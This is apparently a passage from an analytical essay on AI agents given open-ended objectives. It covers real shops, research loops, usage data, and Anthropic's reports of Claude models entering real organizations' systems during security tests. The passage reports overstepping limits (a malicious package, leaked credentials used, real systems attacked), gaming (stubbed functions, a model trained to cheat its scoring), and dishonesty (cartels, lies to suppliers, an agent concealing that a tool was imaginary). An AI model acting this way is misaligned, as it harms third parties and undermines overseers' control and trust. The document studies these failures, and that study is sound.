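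Control over a rival's supplies is the kind of resource Bostrom and Omohundro had in mind, since it is useful for almost any commercial goal. The model pursued it as part of the business it had been given, and the score counted only money, so a lie or a cartel lowered the score only if it led to lost sales. The models also may not have taken their situation seriously. Petersson says that models act differently in a simulation, and that Fable 5 reasoned that its customers weren't real. If so, its cartels may be closer to a bluff in a card game than to what it would do with real competitors. But an operator can't count on a model acting differently in a real business, because the model could mistake that business for a simulation.

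### Shops open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real store in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent named Luna in charge. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs gave Luna a three-year lease, $100,000, a corporate card, internet access, and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Opening a store is a bounded task, but making a profit is open-ended here because Andon Labs didn't intend the shop to close after its first dollar of profit. The $100,000 is a budget, and Luna has to keep choosing stock, prices and staff for as long as the experiment lasts.

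The store resembles the second version of the garden shop, in which the owner asks the system to keep raising profit. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent acts as a kind of chief executive while subagents handle procurement, messages to customers and logistics. Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, set the opening hours, and interviewed and hired the workers.

It is unclear how much Luna decides. Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers". Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it is stuck. But Andon Labs signed the lease, formally employs the staff, and still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. The Next Web concludes that every important decision has followed a human prompt. These accounts are compatible if Luna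 handles routine matters alone and people get involved in expensive or irreversible ones.

The best-known of those decisions was the dismissal in August of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation, made the final decision and carried it out. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs described the decision as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

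Luna has made many smaller mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on sale. The day after the opening, it lost the staff schedule and had to email every employee to ask someone to come in. Two doctors who visited in June found Luna offline, and the clerk wasn't authorized to take their money. They bought two mugs by email over about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

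By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If the store kept losing about $8,000 a month, the money would run out in seven or eight months, long before the lease ends. The losses may slow, since some of the spending was probably on opening the store. Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

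Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, manages everything except making and serving the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

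Both businesses sell real goods to the public, but neither is an ordinary commercial use of agents, because the owner runs them mainly to learn how such agents fail. It can therefore accept losses that would lead another owner to replace the manager.

### A research loop with instructions not to stop

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released *autoresearch* in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a small program that trains a language model, and asks for the lowest possible score in bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen before. As a utility function:

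*U*(*x*) = −(bits per byte)

In practice, the objective has no end. Text isn't perfectly predictable, so there is a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is, and a small model trained for a few minutes won't reach it.

The person writes program.md, which contains the objective and the rules. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model and the training procedure. Under the rules, it may not change prepare.py, which computes the score. In each cycle, the agent modifies train.py, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise restores the old version. At 12 runs an hour, it can try about 100 ideas in a night.

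Most coding agents end their turn when they think they have done enough. Karpathy's instructions forbid this. Once the loop has started, the agent must not pause to ask whether it should continue, because the person may be asleep. If it runs out of ideas, it should think harder. One person sets the open-ended objective, the agent chooses every step after that, and the work ends only when the person interrupts it.

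Unlike the shops, Karpathy's agent produced something its owner wanted. He reported leaving it to work for about two days on nanochat, an open-source project for training small chatbots. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11 percent.

The five-minute training limit also removes one reason to acquire resources. A model usually improves with longer training, so without the limit the agent could get a better score simply by using more computing time. Instead, it has to find a better use for the same five minutes. The objective is still open-ended, but extra machine time can help only by allowing more experiments.

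### A browser and a compiler

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wanted to know how long a large group of agents could work on one program. Its post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) says that in the first attempt, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Agents held their claims for too long, so 20 of them produced about as much as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks, because no agent was responsible for those tasks.

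Cursor then divided the roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start further planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task and submits the change. At the end of a cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. The workers' tasks are bounded, but the planners can keep finding new ones indefinitely, so the judge's decision determines when the work is complete, and how definite that decision can be depends on how definite the project's goal is.

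Cursor used the system on both open-ended and bounded goals. In one project, agents spent nearly a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. This goal was open-ended in practice because web standards are enormous and keep changing, and Cursor didn't specify a smaller set that the browser had to support. Another project, moving Cursor's own code from the interface framework Solid to React, was bounded but took longer, at over three weeks.

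The browser was a demonstration, and its line count is a poor measure of its quality. Developers who downloaded the code soon after the announcement complained that it wouldn't compile, and Cursor then fixed it. The migration was closer to ordinary commercial work because it changed a product that Cursor sells.

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used no planners or orchestrator. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each running in an endless loop like Huntley's. Their job was to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run) that could handle the Linux kernel. Each agent picked what looked like the most obvious next problem and claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder. In two weeks, and for about $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that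 could build Linux for three types of processor.

Carlini still made some planning decisions through the tests. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini changed the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the files and each agent worked on errors in a different part of the remaining files. The agents could then divide the work without a coordinator.

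Building Linux is a bounded objective, since the kernel either compiles or doesn't. But the prompt also asked the agents to keep going until the compiler was perfect. The programs it compiled still ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimizations turned off, and new features often broke old ones. The loop had no test for success, so someone had to end it from outside. One agent did stop itself by accident when it used a command that terminated every process of a certain type, including the one running its own loop.

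### Did the agents try to gain more than they needed?

Only Andon Labs has published a direct search for this in real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. The machines used six AI models and made more than $14,000 in sales. Separate oversight agents read short, overlapping stretches of the machines' messages in real time, and a reasoning model later searched longer stretches for problems that develop slowly. A scheduled message prompted each agent every day to reflect on its goals. The agents could also keep notes, which Andon Labs read after telling them that nobody else could see them.

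Andon Labs found that the agents sought power only to the extent that a growing business would. They often tried to enter new markets and attract more customers. None tried to collect sensitive information from customers, and none refused maintenance or shutdown. In the one deployment with a CEO agent, the two agents below it worked for months without ever trying to overrule it. The CEO agent wrote about its "empire" in increasingly extreme language but took no corresponding actions.

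One exchange came close to a test of resistance to shutdown. An agent based on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart. An Andon Labs employee warned it that continued lying could lead to a different model, closer monitoring or permanent shutdown. The agent promised to stop using the tool, without admitting that it was imaginary, and went on to the next order. It didn't argue against shutdown or try to prevent it.

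Some agents gave away power. One set up a board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman. Another ran a "happy hour" with everything priced at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It calculated that it had taken in $40 for orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill. It asked Andon Labs for help, then canceled the orders.

The other projects give less evidence:

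| Project | Did the organizers report looking for resource-seeking? | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Not as a separate question | Claudius offered a customer a paid security job without authority, and backed down when corrected |
| Vending-Bench | Yes | Cartels, lies to suppliers and a plan to control a competitor |
| Andon Market and the café | Andon Labs watches both for failures of every kind | Mostly forgotten rules and strange orders |
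| autoresearch | No | Changes to the training code and their scores |
| Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler | No | Code, costs and problems of coordination |

Anthropic decided to expand Project Vend to New York and London because employees there wanted their own shops, so the expansion is not an example of the growth the argument predicts. Anthropic does remark that more intelligent and autonomous systems "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight", but this is about future systems, not anything Claudius did.

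The absence of reports in the last two rows is weak evidence. Karpathy, Cursor and Carlini were measuring output, so they might not have mentioned an agent that started a few unnecessary processes. The clean result from the vending machines is stronger evidence because Andon Labs was looking for such behavior, but those agents had little chance to gain anything. A person had to approve the final step of every purchase, so nothing happened when customers impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5. The agents were also poor at business. None made a meaningful profit even with regular help, and an agent willing to sell a truck for $1 is unlikely to realize that having more money would be useful in six months.

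The models in the simulation were newer and better at making money than those running the office machines, and nobody approved their purchases. These are also the runs in which models tried to gain control over others. Because the model, the setting and the degree of supervision all differed, the comparison can't show which of them caused the different results.

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waitlist for Pion, an agent that it says can run any company autonomously, with access to email, phone, a web browser and banking. Pion is a research preview, and Andon Labs presents it as a way to run more such experiments than it could run itself. However, Pion's users will be handing over their own businesses, and some will presumably want to make a profit.

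## How much people and agents each decide: usage data and surveys

Andon Labs' shops and Karpathy's research loop show that people can give an agent an open-ended objective, but not how often they do. The companies that sell agents have the best records of ordinary use, because they can see what their customers type and what the models do next. Anthropic and OpenAI published analyses of their records in 2026. Academic groups have released a public collection of coding sessions, surveys of developers and an index of agent products.

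### Who makes which decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring the split between planning and execution. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a model read the transcripts. For each session, this classifier did the following:

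1. It listed all the meaningful decisions.
2. It labeled each one as planning, which included the choice of approach, or execution, which included the choice of files, code and commands.
3. It attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.
4. It calculated the user's share of each kind.

Suppose the owner of the garden shop asks Claude Code to add a low-stock warning to the shop's website. The owner decides that there should be a warning, that it should appear when fewer than five plants are left, and that the job is done when it displays properly on a phone. Claude decides to leave out seasonal plants. The owner made three of the four planning decisions, or 75 percent. If the owner also makes two of ten execution decisions, by naming a file and a color, the owner's share of execution decisions is 20 percent.

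These invented numbers are close to the real averages. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and about 20 percent of the execution decisions, roughly as we would expect if people set the objectives and delegate the work. But a person types the first prompt in every interactive session, so the study could hardly have found many sessions in which nobody set an objective. Claude's 30 percent of the planning decisions was mostly choices within a person's request, such as leaving out seasonal plants.

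The shares also give every decision equal weight. Choosing to sell plants online and choosing to exclude tulips from a warning would each count as one planning decision, although the first matters far more to the shop.

It is hard to say how accurate the attributions are. Anthropic compared some of the classifiers' labels with automatic logs and found code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code. It is harder to check who made a decision, because no log records it. If Claude proposes three designs and the user picks the second, the decision could be attributed to either of them. The classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, but Anthropic acknowledges that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to establish who decided what.

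A survey of developers supports the general pattern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers rated the autonomy they give coding agents from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Only 34 percent of those who answered let agents plan largely by themselves (a rating of 4 or 5), the lowest figure for any of the 11 activities, compared with 53 percent for testing. The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities, so many developers' habits probably differ greatly from the average.

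### More actions per prompt

Anthropic's June study also counted the actions, such as reading a file or running a command, that Claude took after each prompt. A typical session had about four exchanges between the user and Claude.

| Kind of session | Claude's actions per prompt, approximately |
|---|---|
| The user is a novice at the task | 5 |
| The user makes over 80 percent of execution decisions | 8 |
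| All sessions, on average | 10 |
| The user is an expert at the task | 12 |
| Claude makes over 80 percent of planning decisions | 16 |

Claude takes twice as many actions when it controls the planning as when the user controls the execution. People may hand over the planning more often when a task is large, so this doesn't prove that handing it over causes the extra actions.

Anthropic rates expertise by how precisely people give directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and who tends to correct whom. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. That accountant gets a long run of actions by deciding a lot in advance, but somebody who types "improve my bookkeeping" might get an equally long run by deciding almost nothing. The number of actions per prompt therefore measures how much work people delegate,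 but not whether they have also delegated the objective.

### How long agents work, and when people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of turns in Claude Code. The median was about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

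It then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with narrower work tasks.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on these numbers. It collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish, about 69 percent of them from Claude Code. In the September version of the data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The developers are early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own code repository. Still, two quite different samples both show that most turns are very short and a few are very long.

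Turn length is an imperfect measure of an agent's discretion, because a slow model lengthens a turn and subagents working in parallel shorten it. Subagents are common in ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48 percent of Claude Code sessions.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval, where they approve no actions individually, in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they use it in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

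That is plausible, but both trends could have other explanations. Claude Code requires approval by default, so auto-approval may have risen partly because people found the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions however closely they watched. And the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed. Anthropic uses the finding to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Such rules would slow its own product, so data on missed mistakes would be useful before relying on this argument.

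The two data sets differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3 percent of turns, which they note is much lower than Anthropic's figure, while users interrupted in about 4.5 percent. The gap may be partly due to different definitions, because their example of the agent asking is a call to a dedicated question tool, but a model can also end its turn with a question in plain text.

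The reasons for stopping are more useful here than the rates:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
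| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude offers a choice between approaches, it returns a planning decision to the user. People seldom interrupt to change the objective. Most of the listed reasons for interrupting concern how the work is going, so the user is supervising its execution.

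Claude Code has a mode in which the agent prepares a plan, then calls a tool to leave that mode and start work. Baumann and colleagues found that this call accounts for 0.1 percent of all tool calls in their data but 14.7 percent of the last calls before an interruption. When people can see a whole plan before work starts, many of them reject or redirect it.

More often, users let the agent finish its turn and then objected. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. Including interruptions, they pushed back on about half. The rate was about the same even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code.

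### Agents that other companies build on Claude

Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code leave out runs that no person takes part in. To study those runs, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Again, a model classified each call from its context.

About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87 percent for the simplest goals to 67 percent for the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

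The 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper bound, so at least about 27 percent of the calls had no human involvement. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, the model was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes misclassified calls without human involvement as having it. For example, an agent that moderates a forum reads messages that people wrote, but none of those people is directing it.

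These figures are also shares of tool calls, not of agents, so an agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single reminder. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic also can't reliably link separate API calls into sessions, so it can't tell how an individual action fits into a longer plan.

Some objectives in the same sample are open-ended. Anthropic had the model score each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently, and grouped similar calls. The most autonomous groups included trading cryptocurrency for profit, which scored 7.7, and running periodic "heartbeat" checks on the health of computer systems, which scored 8.0. The two would look much alike in a log of approvals, since both run by themselves for long periods, but only the trading agent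 could always improve its result, by making more money. Anthropic doesn't know whether the trades were real or simulated, and its list shows extreme cases rather than how common they are.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a "deployment overhang", a gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they have in practice. If so, agents could start doing much more on their own without a new model, simply because people changed their settings and habits.

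Anthropic cites as evidence that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas we would expect jumps at each new release if better models were the only cause. It also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A simpler explanation fits this second finding just as well: the models improved and people trusted them accordingly.

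Anthropic also compares its data with a test by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At the time, the 99.9th percentile turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic points out, METR's figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. A model that works ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, which is less than the 42-minute turn. The gap between five hours and 42 minutes could therefore exist even if people gave the model every task it could do.

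Better evidence comes from OpenAI, where employees and customers use the same product very differently. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analyzed Codex data up to June 11, 2026. They counted how many agents each user had working at once at the busiest moment of a week:

| Users | Never more than one agent at a time | Five or more at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Individual customers | 63.9% | A small minority |
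| Customers at organizations | 67.4% | A small minority |
| OpenAI employees | 10.7% | 28.6% |

The median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours that day. At the 99th percentile, employees averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, know the models well and learn from each other, so other people's circumstances at least partly explain why they use agents less. Johnston and colleagues also argue that if capability were all that mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available.

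Customers are delegating larger tasks too. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of active individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6 percent. A model estimated these times for requests from a sample of 0.1 percent of individual accounts whose owners allow OpenAI to train on their data. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, which suggests that people begin with a broad assignment and then refine it.

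Constantin (2026) emphasizes in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that all of this is OpenAI's data about its own product. OpenAI benefits if other companies decide that they are falling behind. The figures also measure how much work people delegate, not who plans it. Someone running five agents may have written a precise brief for each, and would then be doing the orchestrator's job.

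Some of the gap is probably unnecessary caution that will disappear as habits change, and some is a sensible allowance for mistakes. Most people wouldn't leave a model that succeeds only half of the time unsupervised on something important. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59 percent of the code that agents produced survived into what users committed. When agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves.

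### Limits that companies set on purpose

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who build agents for companies describe themselves as cautious. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people building agents, carried out between April and November 2025. Of 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot.

Sixty of those respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these agents, 68 percent take at most 10 steps, and 47 percent take fewer than five. The interviewed teams said they limit the steps deliberately, because longer runs make problems harder, plans less predictable and delays worse.

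Sixteen of the 20 teams use fixed workflows. One of these agents helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The agent decides how to complete each subtask, but its developers set the objective and the sequence. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment where automatic tests check the results.

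Of all the data, Pan and colleagues' findings most clearly support the claim that companies give agents bounded tasks, but their sample isn't representative. They found many participants through their own professional networks, and teams chose whether to take part. They advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data also predates the goal modes and dynamic workflows of 2026, which make long unattended runs much easier to start.

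A step limit can also allow an agent more freedom than it appears to. Fifteen of the 20 systems can work in the background, and some process requests overnight, so the person who intervenes after the tenth step may not do so until the next morning. If one of those ten steps starts a subagent that takes 50 more, it is unclear whether respondents would have answered 10 or 60.

### What products allow

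*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to rate how much autonomy products permit. It covers 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025 and places each on a five-level scale. At level 1, the user directs the work and makes the decisions. At level 5, the agent operates by itself and the user only observes.

| Type of product | Number in the index | Usual level |
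|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3, and higher for features such as deep research |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms, while someone designs an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | | 3 to 5 |

A single autonomy level can mislead on business platforms, where decisions are split between design and running. When designing the agent, an employee chooses what will trigger it, which actions it can take and what it must not do. Afterward, a new email or a change in a database starts the agent, and on at least six of the platforms it can then complete the task without anyone's involvement. The agent is highly autonomous while it runs, but a person may already have made nearly every planning decision.

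In the index, Staufer and colleagues also found documented ways for people to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others, even though those agents act autonomously. Some business platforms offer only a switch that stops every agent or a way to withdraw the deployment. An employee who sees one agent sending wrong invoices would then have to turn off all the others too, and might hesitate to.

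Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on the entries, so the index may have missed stop buttons that no public document mentions. It also describes what people could allow an agent to do, not what they usually allow.

A product's inclusion in the index is not evidence that anyone has given it an open-ended objective. To qualify, an agent must be able to pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money". In practice, an agent met this criterion if it could reliably make three tool calls by itself and work from a general description of a task, so booking a restaurant table could be enough.

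### Where the measurements run out

These data sets omit some unattended runs. Anthropic's June study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity, and OpenAI's figures for running time leave out jobs such as batch scripts. An orchestrator has the most freedom in such runs, since nobody is there to answer a question or reject a plan. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the extreme of this practice as an orchestrator that turns a backlog or a schedule into continuous work, while people step in only when something fails. A survey of interactive sessions would miss most of what such an orchestrator does.

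Goal modes cause a related problem for measures based on single turns. Suppose Codex works toward a goal for 30 turns of ten minutes each, and the harness starts every turn after the first. The agent has worked for five hours without human input, but the longest turn recorded would be ten minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* avoids this by counting everything between one human input and the next as a single turn, so the example would count as one five-hour turn.

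Only Anthropic has measured on a large scale how people and agents divide planning decisions, and only for one product, which is used mainly to write software. Code is unusually easy to test, so people may supervise agents differently in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. The numbers may also be out of date. Emberson reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent usage has recently doubled roughly every month, which would amount to a 64-fold increase if it continued for six months (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

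Even a complete and current record of approvals wouldn't show who set the objective. The garden shop makes this clear. Suppose the owner gives an agent one of two requests, and approves every email and payment in both cases:

| What a researcher might measure | "Prepare the spring campaign" | "Keep raising the shop's profit" |
|---|---|---|
| Who types the prompt | The owner | The owner |
| Share of outside actions the owner approves | 100% | 100% |
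| Length of a typical turn | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Steps before a person steps in | 10 | 10 |
| Who makes most planning decisions | The owner, who asked for six emails by March 1 for under $2,000 | The orchestrator |

Only the last row differs. With the second request, the owner could approve a month of sensible emails without ever deciding that email was the right way to make money. Conversely, Stripe's minions work without asking for approval, but an engineer gives each one a bounded task.

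Of the instruments described here, only Anthropic's decision classifier could distinguish the two requests. But the June study excluded non-interactive runs, so it would have missed the second request if the owner had put it on an hourly timer. Anthropic says finding a way to measure such use is a priority for future work.

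## When an agent pursues something other than its assigned task

Even a full copy of an agent's instructions shows only its assigned objective, which may differ from the one it is pursuing. The pursued objective is whatever best explains the agent's actions, and it can be hard to distinguish from the assigned one because both usually lead to the same behavior. When Sumner's subagents had to make the translated Bun code compile, most of their edits served both working code and a clean compiler report. Their objective became clear only when some of them replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which let the code compile without making it work.

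### One wrong price list, three explanations

Suppose one of the garden shop's five competitors shows its prices only to customers who log in. The price-list subagent should enter "not found" in that competitor's twelve cells, but it returns twelve prices.

The subagent may have guessed passwords until one worked. This would be excessive persistence, because it was still pursuing its assigned task and treated the login page as one more obstacle. It may instead have found the owner's login in a shared folder and assumed it had permission to use it, which would be a misread grant of authority. Or it may have invented the prices because tables full of prices scored well in training. In that case, it learned in training to aim for a good score, and it carries that aim from one task to the next.

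The owner sees twelve prices in every case. To tell the explanations apart, someone has to change one thing about the situation and see whether the behavior changes:

| Change | Excessive persistence | Misread authority | Trained aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an honest way to give up | The agent takes it | Little effect, since the agent thinks it may continue | The agent takes it if it expects no lower score |
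| State clearly that the action is forbidden | The agent stops, but may drift back | The agent stops | The agent stops if it expects the grader to care |
| Change what the agent believes its grader rewards | Little effect | Little effect | Behavior follows the new belief |
| Assign an unrelated task | The problem returns if the task is very hard | The problem returns if permission is unclear | The problem returns wherever the score and the task conflict |

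The explanations can overlap. Training that rewards finished tasks could make a model persistent without giving it any further aim, so evidence that training caused a behavior doesn't show that the model learned such an aim. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader is a better test of whether it did.

### Claude models that entered real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during security tests. Anthropic's alignment assessment in September added a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

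Each test was a bounded task, complete once the model found a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave it access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. In each run, one model worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours, without the safeguards against hacking that released models have.

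In July the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it considered what the models had written about their own beliefs too weak a basis for that claim. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything.

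In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Yet when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one item at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1 percent of cases.

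The investigators also reran the model from points just before harmful actions, with small changes to what it had read. At one point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from 11 to 88 percent, but the model took harmful steps about as often as before. Stating outright that the target was a live public host stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of reruns. A reminder about scope worked in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when three turns of the model's own work followed it.

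This pattern best fits excessive persistence. The model could recognize and obey the limit, but it often stopped obeying it after a few turns of work on the task.

Claude Mythos 5 also did something that resembles the resource gathering in Omohundro's argument. It needed an account to publish the package and thought that registering required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. That failed, and it later found a free way to register. Its task was bounded, but an obstacle was enough to make money useful for as long as the obstacle remained. An agent told to maximize profit would still have had a use for the money afterward.

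### A mistaken permission and two impossible tasks

Claude Opus 4.7 provides the best evidence for misread authority. It recognized that it had reached a real company, but the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this by adding different pieces of evidence:

| What the model saw | Reruns in which it acted on the real system |
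|---|---|
| The original record | 69% |
| Further proof that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A forceful note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |

The model's behavior depended on whether it concluded that it had permission, not on whether the target was real. "Misread" may be too generous, since nobody had written anything that granted permission. When the investigators asked who had authorized the attack and whether the authorization covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. It had considered that question earlier, on its own, in only 1.5 percent of reruns.

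In the other two incidents, the task had become impossible. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It decided that the internet was a complete replica and broke into neighboring systems, which belonged to real third parties. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outside system. The run ended only when its token budget ran out.

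Anthropic reran the research model with a command for ending an impossible task and a promise that using it would carry no penalty. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. Giving the model an honest way to stop therefore had the effect that "not found" is meant to have in the price list. This supports excessive persistence as the explanation, but not conclusively, because a model optimizing only for its score would also have quit once it was told that giving up carried no penalty. Offering the command without the promise would have been a cleaner test.

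The lack of concealment is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that thinks its target is simulated, or that it has permission, has nothing to hide. Claude Mythos 5 also showed a small sign of adjusting its answers to its audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to ordinary follow-up questions and 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

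It is harder to judge whether training gave these models a separate aim. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat its scoring. In a simulated test, this variant attacked an outside service in 38 percent of runs, while no released model did so. Training can therefore make a model much more likely to cross such boundaries. However, the share of training episodes with mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4 to 2.0 percent during Claude Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, and Anthropic found no single cause for the severe form. It also didn't vary what the models in the incidents believed about their graders.

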